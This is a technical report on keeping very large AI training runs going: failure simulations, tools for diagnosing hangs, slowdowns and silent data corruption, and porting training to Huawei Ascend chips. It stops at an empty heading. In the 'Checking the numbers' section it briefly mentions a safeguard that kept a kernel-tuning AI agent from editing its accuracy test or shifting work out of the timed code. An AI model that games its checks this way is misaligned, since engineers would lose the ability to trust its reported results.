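Google simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, which is almost six times the rate in Llama 3's training. The cluster would have a failure every 26 seconds. Restarting everything after each failure would leave 27% of the time for effective training. Dropping the affected chips and continuing would raise that to 58%, and dividing the cluster into eight independent groups would raise it to 88%. These results assume that the software can rearrange the chips within tens of seconds. With a 10-minute restart, ordinary training would make no progress.

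The experiments simulated the failures and used about a thousand real chips. Models with up to nine billion parameters performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), an announcement from Google DeepMind, describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. It calls the method practical for production but does not name a released model trained with it. *MuLoCo*, a version of DiLoCo with a different optimizer, remained competitive with strong conventional training at 15 billion parameters.

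A Chinese team has used loosely synchronised training in production at a larger scale. *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 100-billion-parameter model for 33 days on up to nine clusters, with more than 10,000 accelerators in total. Coordinating the clusters took less than 6% of the training time. In a small preliminary test, a simple version of the method failed when the clusters ran at different speeds, so the team added a penalty to stabilise the updates.

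Of the 41 failures the team lists, 31 happened in one newly built cluster. Each of the 41 would have stopped all the chips in a single synchronous run. But with only one failure every 19 hours, 10-minute restarts would have taken about 1% of the running time, less than the coordination took. The team benefited mainly from being able to combine clusters that were too small on their own.

### Whether failures limit the size of a run

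Epoch AI argues that hardware failures will not limit the size of training runs in the near or medium term. It assumes one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours and calculates the cluster size at which the average time between failures would equal the time needed to save a checkpoint. If saving to storage takes 2.5 seconds, the limit is about 70 million GPUs. Saving to the memory of other GPUs takes 0.32 seconds, which raises the limit to about 560 million. For larger models trained on larger clusters, Epoch AI finds no practical limit.

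These figures are much too high for a cluster that restarts completely after each failure. Epoch AI's formula counts only the time spent saving checkpoints and repeating lost work. It leaves out the time lost to recovery, though Epoch AI lists this as an effect of failures and estimates that loading a checkpoint alone would have taken about five minutes for Llama 3. At the failure rate Epoch AI assumes, a cluster of 300,000 GPUs would fail every 10 minutes. If a restart also took 10 minutes, the run would make no progress.

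At the lower failure rate of Meta's later job on 32,000 GPUs, the limit would be about 500,000 GPUs. The real limit is probably lower in both cases because connection time grows with the cluster. A run on all of Colossus 2's roughly 440,000 processors would already be in this range.

Epoch AI's broader conclusion may still be right, because engineers do not have to restart the whole cluster. Its article suggests recovering from other replicas and keeping spare servers ready, and Meta has since done both. If each failure stopped the cluster for three minutes, the limit would be about a million GPUs at Epoch AI's failure rate. In Google's simulation, 2.4 million unreliable chips split into 16 independent groups reached 86% effective training time, though they failed as often as about 14 million chips would at Epoch AI's rate.

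Epoch AI also acknowledged that much engineering work remained and that only Google had demonstrated recovery from GPU memory at the time. The practical limit will therefore vary between developers for the next few years. A developer that can only restart everything would get little from a cluster of several hundred thousand GPUs, while one that has mastered partial recovery could use most of it.

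## Finding faults that raise no error

Fast recovery depends on knowing which machine to replace. Many faults produce an error message that names a GPU or a program, and software can act on it within seconds. But a run can also hang, slow down or compute wrong numbers without an error message. Restarting without finding the cause may return the faulty machine to the run.

These faults take up much of engineers' time. *CCL-D* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 interruptions over three months on a 1,000-GPU cluster at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Hangs and slowdowns made up 35% of the incidents but took 59% of the diagnosis time, or 70 hours. On average, each took a little over two hours to diagnose, compared with about 50 minutes for the other incidents.

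### When a run hangs

In a hang, the training log stops and no GPU makes progress. Eventually one GPU reports that a collective has timed out, but that GPU is often healthy and was waiting for another GPU that never joined.

The blockage also spreads from group to group. If one GPU stops during a tensor-parallel exchange, its partners wait for it. Their pipeline stage then sends nothing to its neighbours, so those stages wait too. The other replicas finish their work and wait at the gradient exchange, so most of the cluster appears to be stuck there, even though the fault is elsewhere.

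Meta built a tool that follows this chain back to its start. Every 5 to 20 seconds, it collects records from the communication software on all GPUs. As Salpekar and colleagues explain, it first builds a graph of which collectives are waiting for which others. The chain starts at the collective that isn't waiting for any other, which in this example is the tensor-parallel exchange. The tool then builds a second graph of the GPUs within that collective to show which never joined, which joined but made no progress, and which one the rest are waiting for. The analysis takes less than five seconds, even for jobs on 32,000 GPUs or more.

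To test the tool, Meta's engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures that made jobs hang. The tool identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases. In the rest, it produced a short list that included the faulty server, usually because it was hard to tell whether the sender or the receiver was at fault. The test jobs used only hundreds of GPUs each, and deliberate failures may be easier to diagnose than natural ones, so the tool could be less accurate in a very large run.

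Ant Group's system, CCL-D, also counts the send and receive operations within each collective. If a GPU's count of collectives has not increased, that GPU never joined the collective. If all GPUs joined but some are not stuck, the ones that are not stuck probably ran a different operation from the rest. If all are stuck, CCL-D flags the GPU with the fewest sends and receives for a suspected hardware fault. Over a year, mismatched operations caused 59% of Ant Group's hangs, hardware faults caused 29%, and GPUs that never joined caused 12%.

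In the month before Ant Group introduced CCL-D, engineers located four hangs, taking an average of 47 hours to find each one. In a month with CCL-D, the system located 18, taking about six minutes for each. It waits for five of those minutes to rule out normal delays, since 97% of stalls longer than that never clear up by themselves. However, the two months had different faults, and many of the incidents were in small jobs.

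### Removing a whole group of machines

ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, can respond to a fault without identifying the exact machine responsible. It collects stack traces, which list the functions that each program is in the middle of running. It also collects them from the helper programs that load data and save checkpoints, because these can hold up a run too. ByteRobust groups identical traces and treats the most common ones as coming from healthy machines. It then looks for a parallel group shared by the machines with unusual traces, and removes every machine in that group.

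In an example from Wan and colleagues, 12 of 16 machines had finished the backward pass and were waiting to exchange gradients. Of the other four, one was stuck in an all-gather, one was trying to send gradients and two were trying to receive them. These four formed a pipeline group, so ByteRobust removed them all and restarted the run.

Usually only one or two of the eight or so machines in such a group are faulty. If seven healthy machines sit idle for three days of testing, ByteDance loses about 4,000 GPU-hours. Diagnosing one hang by hand took more than an hour and a half, and a job on 9,600 GPUs would lose over 14,000 GPU-hours if it had to wait that long. In another case, ByteRobust removed six machines, and several days of background testing showed that two had defective cores.

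If a tool can find the exact server in seconds, it is better to remove only that server, especially when spare machines are scarce. ByteRobust kept four spares ready for a job on 1,024 servers, and replacing a group of eight would take twice that many. Removing the whole group is better when no tool can reliably identify the faulty server. Wan and colleagues find this particularly useful on new hardware, because diagnostic tools take time to mature.

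Replacing machines doesn't help if the code is at fault. In two long ByteDance jobs, removing groups of machines resolved 24 hangs and slowdowns, while going back to an earlier version of the code resolved 25.

### When a run slows down

In a slow run, network traffic and calculation speed fall on every machine at once, because the healthy GPUs wait for the slow one.

Meta's tool looks for slow GPUs by measuring how long each one spends in collectives, the operations in which GPUs exchange data. Suppose a collective among eight GPUs takes one second once all of them have joined. Seven are ready after 10 seconds and the last after 17. The seven healthy GPUs each spend eight seconds in the collective, including seven seconds of waiting, while the slow one spends only one. The tool adds up each GPU's time in collectives and flags those with the lowest totals as possibly slow. An engineer who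 looked for the longest communication times would blame the healthy GPUs. The 97.8% accuracy figure covers only hangs, so it doesn't measure how well this method works.

If the network itself is slow, all the GPUs spend a long time in the collective. CCL-D uses a simple ratio to tell the two situations apart:

P = (T_max − T_min) / (T_max − T_base)

T_max and T_min are the longest and shortest times that any GPU spends in the collective, and T_base is the normal time. In the example, P is (8 − 1)/(8 − 1) = 1, so a GPU was late because of its own work. If a bad link made the exchange take eight seconds for everyone, P would be (8 − 8)/(8 − 1) = 0. When P is above 0.6, CCL-D identifies the GPU with the shortest time in the collective as the cause. When P is below 0.4, it identifies the GPU that is sending or receiving data most slowly. When P is between those values, it checks for both problems.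 At Ant Group, slow computation caused 82% of slowdowns, slow communication 11%, and a mixture 7%.

A GPU may finish its computation late because the chip is faulty, because it has longer texts to process, or because its program is clearing unused data from memory. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) proposes giving the same work to the GPUs that hold the same part of the model in different replicas. A GPU that is still slower than the others probably has a fault.

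During a slowdown, ByteRobust compares stack traces every ten seconds and flags the group with the most unusual ones. After five rounds, it removes the group flagged most often. Diagnosis can itself cause a slowdown. In one case at ByteDance, an Nvidia diagnostic program cancelled a setting that fixed the GPUs' clock speed, which slowed them down.

### When the numbers are wrong

Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error. Engineers may see a sudden jump in the loss (the model's prediction error), an invalid value called NaN ("not a number"), or nothing unusual.

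The source is hard to find because training mixes the replicas' results at every step. Each of N replicas calculates a gradient g, and the collective averages them and returns the result to all. If one replica's gradient contains an error e, all of them receive:

shared gradient = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N + e/N

Every replica then makes the same wrong update. Their parameters still match, so comparing them afterwards doesn't reveal which one caused the error. Averaging reduces the error, but a single wrong bit can turn 3.141 into 3,248, which still leaves an error of about 25 when averaged over 128 replicas. The next checkpoint will also contain the damage, so engineers may have to restart from an older one.

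The fault that made 32 parameters suddenly jump at Meta was easier to find than most, because it damaged only one expert in one layer. But Meta traced 37 interruptions to seven servers, about five per server, so a bad server could evidently disrupt training repeatedly before engineers removed it.

Meta's repeat-training test for such servers works only if healthy runs match exactly. Normally, healthy runs can differ slightly because GPUs may add numbers in a different order and so round them differently. The engineers therefore used the same data in each run, switched off some attention optimisations, and disabled the software's automatic selection of algorithms.

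Even so, a test may miss a fault that appears only occasionally. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the machines causing one error, which affected only certain number formats. Nvidia's diagnostic program catches only about 70% of silent corruption at ByteDance. ByteDance therefore also has each machine run one training step of a small model and checks that every bit of the result is correct.

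If that fails too, ByteRobust replays a shortened version of the job on small groups of machines. For example, it can divide 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, into six groups of four in each round. Machines 12, 13, 14 and 15 form one group in the first round, and machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 form one in the second. If the error appears in both of these groups, machine 13 must be the cause. Two rounds are enough only if a single machine is faulty and the fault occurs in both.

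Google catches many errors while training continues. *Gemini* (2023) estimated that silent corruption would affect training every week or two, and described finding it by replaying computations and testing idle machines. In earlier large runs, finding the source could take many hours. For Gemini 2.5, the software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared each chip's checksums (short summaries of intermediate results), which usually identified faulty chips within minutes.

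According to *Gemini 2.5*, Google repeated about 0.25% of steps to check for hardware corruption and found it in 6% of those repeats, or about one in every 6,700 steps overall. The other 94% were false alarms, but each wasted little more than the time needed to repeat a step. Google could add this check fairly easily because a single program coordinates all its chips.

### Which errors harm the model

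Many hardware errors do no lasting harm. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated defects in the design of Nvidia's H100 chip and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then introduced such errors into 7,664 complete training runs of two small models. Depending on the model and number format, 57% to 76% of runs ended with prediction errors within 1% of normal.

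A defect active in up to 1% of steps had no measurable effect on the final prediction error, but defects active in 5% or more could cause serious damage. Errors early in training were also more harmful than later ones.

Errors in the parameters' own gradients did little damage, even though these gradients go directly into the update. Averaging across GPUs diluted the errors, and the optimizer smoothed them out over several steps. Errors in the forward pass, or in the gradients that pass from layer to layer, were much more harmful. The replicas average the effects of these errors too, but by then one wrong value may have affected the gradients of many parameters.

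The number format determined how visible the damage was. With the smaller model and 8-bit numbers, 42% of runs crashed, but only 0.5% finished with noticeably different prediction errors. With FP16, a common 16-bit format, 17% crashed and 11% finished with different prediction errors. A crash wastes time, but engineers know about it. Watching the loss is not enough to catch the other faults, because some models whose loss looked almost normal still did worse on two language tests.

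These percentages do not predict what would happen in a frontier run, because the larger of the two models had 355 million parameters and the team used only 16 GPUs. On thousands of GPUs, averaging would dilute one chip's errors more, but the run would also last longer and include more chips that could develop faults.

Other research suggests that the size of an error is a poor guide to how much harm it does. *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that some large errors fade, while others bias later updates and cause lasting damage. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, 2026) found, in tests on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, that detecting suspicious updates and repeating the latest step could effectively limit the damage.

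### A rare bug in a simple sum

Software bugs can look like hardware faults. OpenAI staff described an example in a recorded discussion about training GPT-4.5, a very large language model. The run crashed once every hundred or thousand steps, according to quotations in *GPT-4.5*, a page of notes on the discussion. The crash was "very easy to dismiss", but the team kept looking for the cause.

According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of the same discussion, the cause was a bug in a simple summation in PyTorch, a widely used open-source framework. It had received the fewest votes when the team voted on possible causes. An engineer found it by reading the code and noticing a path that most users would never trigger. Fixing it also solved several other problems that had seemed unrelated.

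A small test can easily miss such a bug. If a crash happens once per thousand steps and every chip is equally likely to trigger it, a run with a hundredth of the chips would crash only once per 100,000 steps. OpenAI used custom kernels for its main calculations but PyTorch's standard code for less important operations.

Engineers can catch some software errors before they reach a large run. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) maintains its own version of the training library TorchTitan and merged 46 updates from the original in seven weeks. After each update, a test runs 50 training steps and checks that the loss, gradient size and peak memory use exactly match earlier results. The test detects unintended changes but would usually miss a bug that appears once in a thousand steps.

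### What software and AI agents can do

Software now handles much of the routine diagnosis. ByteRobust checks the hardware, removes suspect machines, retries, undoes recent code changes and finally replays the job on small groups of machines. Only 1.2% of failures in 19 large jobs required the replay. Wrong numbers still take much longer to resolve than clear faults. In two ByteDance jobs, resolving a NaN took 71 minutes on average, compared with 10 seconds for a GPU memory error.

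SCOUT aims to use one method for all three kinds of fault. It compares the progress, speed and results of GPUs that should be doing the same thing in different replicas, and flags any that differ from the majority as possibly faulty. Large runs often have enough replicas for this. One configuration of Llama 3, for example, had 128. But a software bug that affects every replica in the same way would produce no difference to detect.

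AI can also help investigate faults that existing rules don't cover. Wan and colleagues mention an earlier system in which a language model reads error logs, but a hang may leave nothing useful in the logs. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) gives a more detailed account from OpenAI. It concerns a database service for ChatGPT rather than a training run, but the engineers faced a similar problem of unexplained crashes that could come from hardware or software.

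The engineers first ruled out hardware, because the crashes occurred in several regions and on different types of machine. They spent days examining individual crashes, but neither they nor ChatGPT could find an explanation that fitted the evidence. They then decided to study every crash from the previous year and had ChatGPT write a program to classify them.

The engineers had been looking for one cause of the crashes, but there were two. Some crashes came from a single faulty computer. They stopped when the engineers removed it, although several weeks of stress tests failed to reproduce the fault. The other crashes came from an 18-year-old bug in an open-source library, which appeared only if a signal arrived within a window of about a tenth of a nanosecond.

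ChatGPT did the laborious sorting of crashes, while people recognised that their approach was failing and chose a new one. The investigation took place in the first half of 2026, so agents may do more of this by now. Training teams still make similar judgements about when a strange reading deserves attention. OpenAI's staff estimated that about half of the worrying signs during GPT-4.5's training turned out to be harmless, and compared interpreting them to reading tea leaves.

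## Moving a training run to Huawei's Ascend chips

ByteDance, DeepSeek and Meta learned to run large clusters mostly on Nvidia chips, with software that Nvidia and its users had refined for years. A company that switches to Huawei's Ascend chips has to replace much of that software, then make sure the model still trains correctly and at a reasonable speed.

### The layers of software

Nvidia's software is centred on CUDA, its platform for programming GPUs. ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* describes this software ecosystem as one of three foundations of Nvidia's market position, along with its hardware and networking. Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is CANN, the Compute Architecture for Neural Networks.

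| Layer | Nvidia | Huawei | What a large run needs from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Nvidia driver | Ascend driver | Access to every chip and accurate fault reports |
| Runtime, compiler and ready-made kernels | CUDA and its libraries | CANN | A fast kernel for every operation, in both the forward and backward pass |
| Languages for new kernels | CUDA C++, Triton, TileLang | Ascend C, PyPTO, Ascend versions of Triton and TileLang | Control over the chip's memory and computing units |
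| Communication library | NCCL | HCCL | Fast collectives among thousands of chips |
| General framework | PyTorch | PyTorch with the torch_npu adapter, or MindSpore | Automatic calculation of gradients, and merging of small operations |
| Training framework | Megatron | MindSpeed with Megatron | Parallelism, sharding and checkpoints |

Most developers who already have a model in PyTorch keep it there. The torch_npu adapter translates each PyTorch operation into a CANN kernel, which lets much of the model's code stay the same. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that China Telecom trained a model on 8,192 Ascend chips using MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to PyTorch.

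The versions of all these layers have to be compatible. *From Experience to Expertise* (2026), which tests AI-written Ascend kernels, lists a working combination: driver 25.5.1, CANN 8.5.1, Python 3.11.14, torch_npu 2.9.0 and a preliminary release of vLLM-Ascend, a program for running finished models.

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes in detail what happens when versions don't match. Yu ran two services based on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. Changing one version, patch or setting could silently affect the results or stability, so every upgrade meant patching, tuning and checking again. A team whose training run lasts for weeks therefore has a strong reason to stay on one set of versions, even when a newer release fixes a known fault.

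### Getting the program to run

Engineers usually start from a program that works on Nvidia chips and look for operations that CANN lacks or handles differently. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes this for a model that works with images and text. The GPU version ran its experts with a Triton kernel, so the developers rebuilt that part around a matrix multiplication from torch_npu.

Attention was harder, because Huawei's merged kernels handle some inputs differently from Nvidia's. The model uses a mask to control which tokens can draw on which others, and the developers chose a simpler form of attention for training because it applies the mask exactly as they specified. The Ascend software had an advantage in inference, because it could load the experts' parameters directly, while the GPU version had to convert them and keep a second copy.

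Yu needed twelve patches to Huawei's version of the inference software before both services worked. Its developers had tested many features separately but not together. Several faults appeared only when Yu divided the model into two pipeline stages, because the standard setup used one. Yu also found little public documentation and a small community, so each team has to rediscover many of the necessary settings.

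A program that runs may still be very slow. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TrainBridge*, moved training programs from Nvidia's H100 to the Ascend 910C. Their main test was a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as quickly as possible on eight H100s. They compared one of the winning programs on both chips:

| Version | Training time |
|---|---|
| H100, with PyTorch's compiler | 128 seconds |
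| H100, without the compiler | 338 seconds |
| 910C, first working version | 563 seconds |

The compiler merges and rearranges operations so that the chip runs fewer kernels and moves less data. On the Ascend chips, it could not produce a working version of the whole program. This accounts for most of the gap, since the H100 is also 2.6 times slower without the compiler. That leaves a factor of about 1.7. The 910C has about 76% of the H100's peak speed, which would explain a factor of 1.3.

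The gap was smaller for programs that people had tuned less for Nvidia chips, because porting them lost less of that work. Two of the contest's earliest winners took about twice as long on the 910C as on the H100, while most later ones took more than four times as long.

Chen and colleagues recovered part of it with a general coding agent using GPT-5.6 Sol, which in 12 hours cut the time from 563 seconds to 419 on average. When the agent could also see what the compiler had changed on the H100, it reached 283 seconds. Across 27 of the contest's programs, this method reduced the average gap from 4.0 times to 2.0.

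### Rewriting kernels for two kinds of unit

Each core of an Ascend chip has a matrix unit for multiplying matrices and a vector unit for simpler operations on long rows of numbers. Separate circuits move data between the chip's main memory and small buffers next to these units. A fast kernel schedules the transfers so that the next piece of data arrives while the units are still working on the current one. Developers who write kernels in Ascend C also have to write a CPU program that determines how the work is divided, and the kernel has to follow the same division.

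*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute further trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 910C chips. With the published open-source recipe, MFU was 11.67%. Better kernels, a new layout and better coordination with the CPUs raised it to 34.22%, so the same chips did almost three times as much work in the same time.

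The ordinary matrix multiplications already kept the matrix unit busy 85% to 95% of the time. The newer parts of the model ran less efficiently. DeepSeek-V4 uses sparse attention, in which each token draws only on selected earlier tokens. The backward pass of this operation took 17% of all computing time, but the vector unit was calculating for less than a tenth of that and spent the rest mainly waiting for data.

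Neighbouring tokens nearly always select the same data, but the kernel fetched it again for each token. Processing several neighbours together made the operation up to 1.24 times as fast. A simpler kernel, which rescales numbers to a standard range, had been handling the parts of the data one after another. Reorganising that kernel cut its running time from 20.9 milliseconds to 1.8.

Many small operations also slowed training. The profiled chips launched 206,503 kernels in one training step, of which 40,063 only converted numbers from one format to another. Many of these conversions came from one instruction in the model's code that turned 16-bit numbers into 32-bit ones too early, which doubled the data that later kernels had to move. The engineers rewrote the kernels to load 16-bit numbers and convert them inside the chip, where the extra width adds little overhead.

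An AI agent also did some of this tuning. *SLAI T-Rex* notes that AI models have learned from large amounts of public CUDA code, while Ascend's design and languages are much less common. The engineers had the agent build its own collection of techniques from tests on real chips, because they found that fixed instructions limited what it tried.

A company training a new model can also design it to suit the chip, which isn't possible when moving an existing model. In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei's Pangu Team explains that the matrix unit multiplies blocks of 16 by 16 numbers. The team recommends making grid dimensions multiples of 256, so that the grids still divide evenly into these blocks after tensor parallelism splits them. It used a simulator to compare about 10,000 designs before choosing one with 718 billion parameters.

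### Checking the numbers

Because of rounding, two kinds of chip rarely give exactly the same results, so engineers have to decide how large a difference to accept. In the language-model contest, Chen and colleagues required the Ascend version to reach the target prediction error at the same training step as the original. When they tuned three other programs, they allowed the final error to differ by at most 0.01 from that of the first Ascend version. This check shows whether tuning changed the result, but it would not reveal a mistake already in the first version.

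Yu found that many of the hardest faults produced wrong numbers without causing a crash. DeepSeek-V4-Flash carries several versions of each token's data from layer to layer. At the boundary between pipeline stages, the software merged these versions into one and then copied it, which made them all identical and corrupted the output without any error message. A test with a single pipeline stage would not have found this fault.

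Yu recommends running the same input through a trusted version of the model and comparing the results layer by layer. The first layer whose results differ by more than rounding error is the place to start looking. For training, engineers must also compare gradients, since a kernel that is correct in the forward pass can still be wrong in the backward pass. Huawei provides tools, such as msDebug and msSanitizer, for printing values inside a kernel and finding memory errors.

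Checks like these are especially important when an AI agent writes the kernels. The agent in *SLAI T-Rex* could not edit its own accuracy test. It also could not move calculations out of the timed part of the program, which would have made a kernel look faster without saving any work.

### Tuning communication

Before the engineers improved the layout in *SLAI T-Rex*, communication took up 52% of the time the chips spent running kernels. Tensor and data parallelism accounted for almost half of that communication time, pipeline parallelism for 37%, and sending tokens to experts for only 15%.

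Limited memory was part of the cause. A 910C processor has 64 gigabytes, so a simple layout needed tensor groups of four to fit the model. The engineers instead used groups of two for attention and did not split individual experts. They also moved optimizer state to the CPUs' memory. While a chip updates one portion of the parameters, the software fetches the optimizer state for the next, so most of the transfer time adds no delay.

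They considered a schedule related to the one DeepSeek had used on its H800s, which overlaps expert traffic with other work. They rejected it because it needs more memory and because expert traffic was a small part of the problem on a supernode's fast network.

Huawei's engineers had the opposite problem with Pangu Ultra MoE, because its expert groups spanned several ordinary servers. Like DeepSeek, they reduced traffic between servers. Each server first shares its tokens with the three others in the group, which then pass them to the right experts over their faster internal links.

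### Scaling up in stages

Engineers normally begin with a few chips, where tests use less compute, and add more once the results are right. The Pangu Team first checked its simulator against a small model on 128 chips. The simulator predicted 3.03 seconds for a forward and backward pass that took 3.40. The team later repeated the comparison for the full model on about 6,000 chips, where the simulator predicted 15.49 seconds and the measured time was 17.20. Both predictions were about 10% too low, which suggests that engineers can use a small test to estimate a simulator's error at a larger scale.

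Making training fast on the large cluster still took a lot of work. An early version of the training system had an MFU of 18.9% on about 4,000 chips. The final version reached 30.0% on about 6,000 chips and processed 2.4 times as many tokens per second. The larger cluster accounts for a factor of 1.5, and better use of the chips accounts for the other factor of 1.6. Some of the gain came from balancing the pipeline, which cut the pipeline's idle time from 19% to 10%.

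A service can start successfully and still crash later. One of Yu's services completed its warm-up, then crashed on the first real request because the request used code that the warm-up had not run. Other crashes came only under sustained load, when a kernel tried to access a memory address outside the permitted range. The error messages included a code and the state of the chip, but not enough to find the cause. Yu had a separate program check the service every 30 seconds and restart it when necessary.

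An inference service can tolerate an occasional restart because other servers can take over the work, but in synchronous training the same crash would stop the entire cluster. Yu's server had 16 chips, and Chen and colleagues used at most eight, so their accounts cover faults in kernels and frameworks but not those that appear among thousands of chips.

### How the software has changed since 2025

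Huawei opened CANN's source code in 2025. By July 2026, the community around it had 67 projects, more than 12.44 million lines of code and over 3,500 developers active each month, according to Huawei figures reported by 凤凰网科技. These figures don't measure how well CANN's kernels work.

Outside companies and universities can now take part in CANN's development through special interest groups, according to 中国青年网's *CANN开源开放打造AI人才培养和创新黑土地* (2026). The community also offers a free online environment for writing Ascend kernels and an AI assistant that writes, repairs and tunes code.

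Open code lets engineers read and change a kernel that fails, but they still need the skill to do so. Yu's study, published in July 2026 after the code was opened, still describes the crashes inside kernels as almost impossible to debug from the inference software. To install a new kernel, engineers must also build it for the right chip, register it with the CPU software, connect it to Python and test it. *AscendGYM* (2026), a benchmark for kernel writing, includes a system just for these steps.

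DeepSeek made some of the most important additions. On September 30, 2026, it released Ascend support for TileLang, an open-source language for writing kernels, and for five of its own libraries, including DeepGEMM for matrix multiplication, FlashMLA for attention and DeepEP for communication between experts. Other teams spent the most effort on operations like these, which DeepSeek had already tuned for its own models.

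On December 1, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for customers. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system already handles substantial traffic on Ascend 950 chips. In a two-hour sample, it produced about 138 tokens per second per request. Half of the requests received their first token within 277 milliseconds, although requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. The system had already processed and stored most of that input, which makes a fast start much easier.

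*Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) explains that developers had long tuned inference software for CUDA, and that adapting it to Ascend took a lot of time and brought slow returns. With DeepInfer, other companies can start from code that already works in a commercial service. DeepInfer also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so these companies can compare how the same system runs on both.

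### Whether the software is mature

Shan and Patel called Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed" in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (October 2026). They write for SemiAnalysis, which had tested the new Ascend 950PR and studied DeepSeek's releases. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's software by 2028, or even 2027.

This and Yu's account of twelve patches three months earlier can both be accurate, though they seem hard to reconcile. Yu used an older chip and an older version of the inference software, and expected later releases to fix several of the faults. The models also combined some of the least tested features. DeepSeek has more engineers and knows its own models far better than an outside team does.

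New models often have problems on other chips too. SemiAnalysis reported that Huawei had demonstrated inference support for DeepSeek-V4 on the day the model was released. Nvidia's own inference software did not work well with the model at first, and SemiAnalysis had to repair part of the code. AMD's software also had problems. Twelve patches would seem less striking if Yu had also said how many the same services needed on Nvidia chips.

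The evidence that Ascend is mature is fairly strong for inference, at least for popular models that Huawei or DeepSeek has tuned, but weaker for training. Training needs a backward pass for every operation and much more memory than inference, and small numerical errors can build up over many thousands of steps. DeepInfer's success provides little evidence about how well Ascend handles these demands.

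The 950PR is also a poor guide to training, because Huawei designed it mainly for the first stage of inference, in which a model reads its input. According to TrendForce, the version for training is the 950DT, whose memory is 2.5 times as fast as the 950PR's. Epoch AI lists the 950DT's release for the last quarter of 2026, so developers have had little time to learn how it behaves in a large run.

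Accounts of training published in 2026 describe more unfinished work. In June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers were doing well in inference but struggling with training. The compiler failure that Chen and colleagues describe dates from October, the same month as Shan and Patel's assessment. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) says that DeepSeek does not plan to train its V5 model on the Ascend 950 until 2027.

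*SLAI T-Rex* is the best evidence for a more favourable view of training on Ascend chips. The 34% MFU it reports is respectable for a mixture-of-experts model and shows the 910C can train a very large model of this kind efficiently. But the open-source recipe reached only a third of that figure. Getting to 34% required a team that could rewrite kernels, whereas a mature system would give most users good performance from the start.

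### Uneven chips

Some of the remaining difficulty comes from the chips themselves. Shan and Patel explain that only a fraction of Huawei's processor dies and memory stacks meet the intended specification. Huawei sorts both by quality and combines weaker processors with weaker memory, which produces many variants of one chip with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. Nvidia sorts only its processors this way.

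These variants complicate training even if every chip works correctly. A kernel that divides its work evenly among the cores of one variant may leave some cores idle on another. If a synchronous run mixes variants and gives them equal work, the faster chips wait for the slower ones. Engineers can avoid this by using a single variant, but that limits how many chips they can put in one run.

Manufacturing defects also reduce how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI notes that the Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 for the 910C. Huawei probably chose smaller dies because each one is less likely to contain a defect. A low share of usable dies makes chips scarcer and more expensive, but it doesn't mean the chips Huawei sells break down more often.

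A crash on an Ascend chip may come from software rather than bad hardware. Yu's error messages came from the chip, but the crashes depended on the load and the size of the data, and Yu suspects Huawei's kernels. Engineers can test this by running the same work on other chips. If it crashes there too, the software is probably at fault. If it crashes on only one chip, they should replace that chip.

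## What has been trained on Ascend so far

Developers have pre-trained more than 40 large models on Ascend chips, according to 快科技's *撑起万亿大模型！华为昇腾950超节点获全球顶级大奖* (2026), a Chinese news report about a prize for Huawei's latest supernode. A few months earlier, Shen knew of no top Chinese model pre-trained on domestic chips (*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, 2026). Both can be right, because a count of models doesn't measure their size or quality.

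### What to check in a claim

"Trained on Ascend" can describe very different amounts of work. In pre-training, a model learns from trillions of tokens, while post-training adjusts a finished model with far fewer. One post-training test in *SLAI T-Rex* ran for 800 steps of about a million tokens each, for a total of 0.84 billion. Reflection AI pre-trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 28,000 times as many.

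The number of chips matters because many problems appear only at scale, but it means little without the length of the run. If Ascend chips failed as often as those in Llama 3's training, a run on 128 of them would stop about once every 16 days, and a run on 8,192 would stop about every six hours. A short run on 128 chips would probably finish without testing the team's recovery methods.

A full account would also include the run's MFU and interruptions. The source of these figures matters because a chip maker has an interest in reporting success.

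The last check is the model's quality. A fast, stable run can still produce a poor model, for example because a kernel calculates slightly wrong gradients. Benchmark scores can reveal this, especially if outsiders can repeat the tests.

### Huawei's own expert model, May 2025

Huawei trained the dense model Pangu Ultra on Ascend before it published its account of Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters. It ran every stage of the MoE model's training on about 6,000 chips, with an MFU of 30.0%. *Pangu Ultra MoE* reports a speed of 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 126 billion per day. At that rate, training on 10 trillion tokens would take 79 days.

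Huawei assesses that the model performs about as well as DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous that January. If so, it was a strong model for its time. The chip count and MFU are also respectable.

However, the team worked for Huawei, which makes the chips, so they could choose a model design that suited the hardware and ask colleagues to fix the software. Shan and Patel write that, despite Pangu, Huawei has no frontier lab to prove what its chips can do. The run therefore shows that Huawei's own engineers could train a very large mixture-of-experts model on Ascend, but not whether a customer could.

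### DeepSeek's attempt to train R2, August 2025

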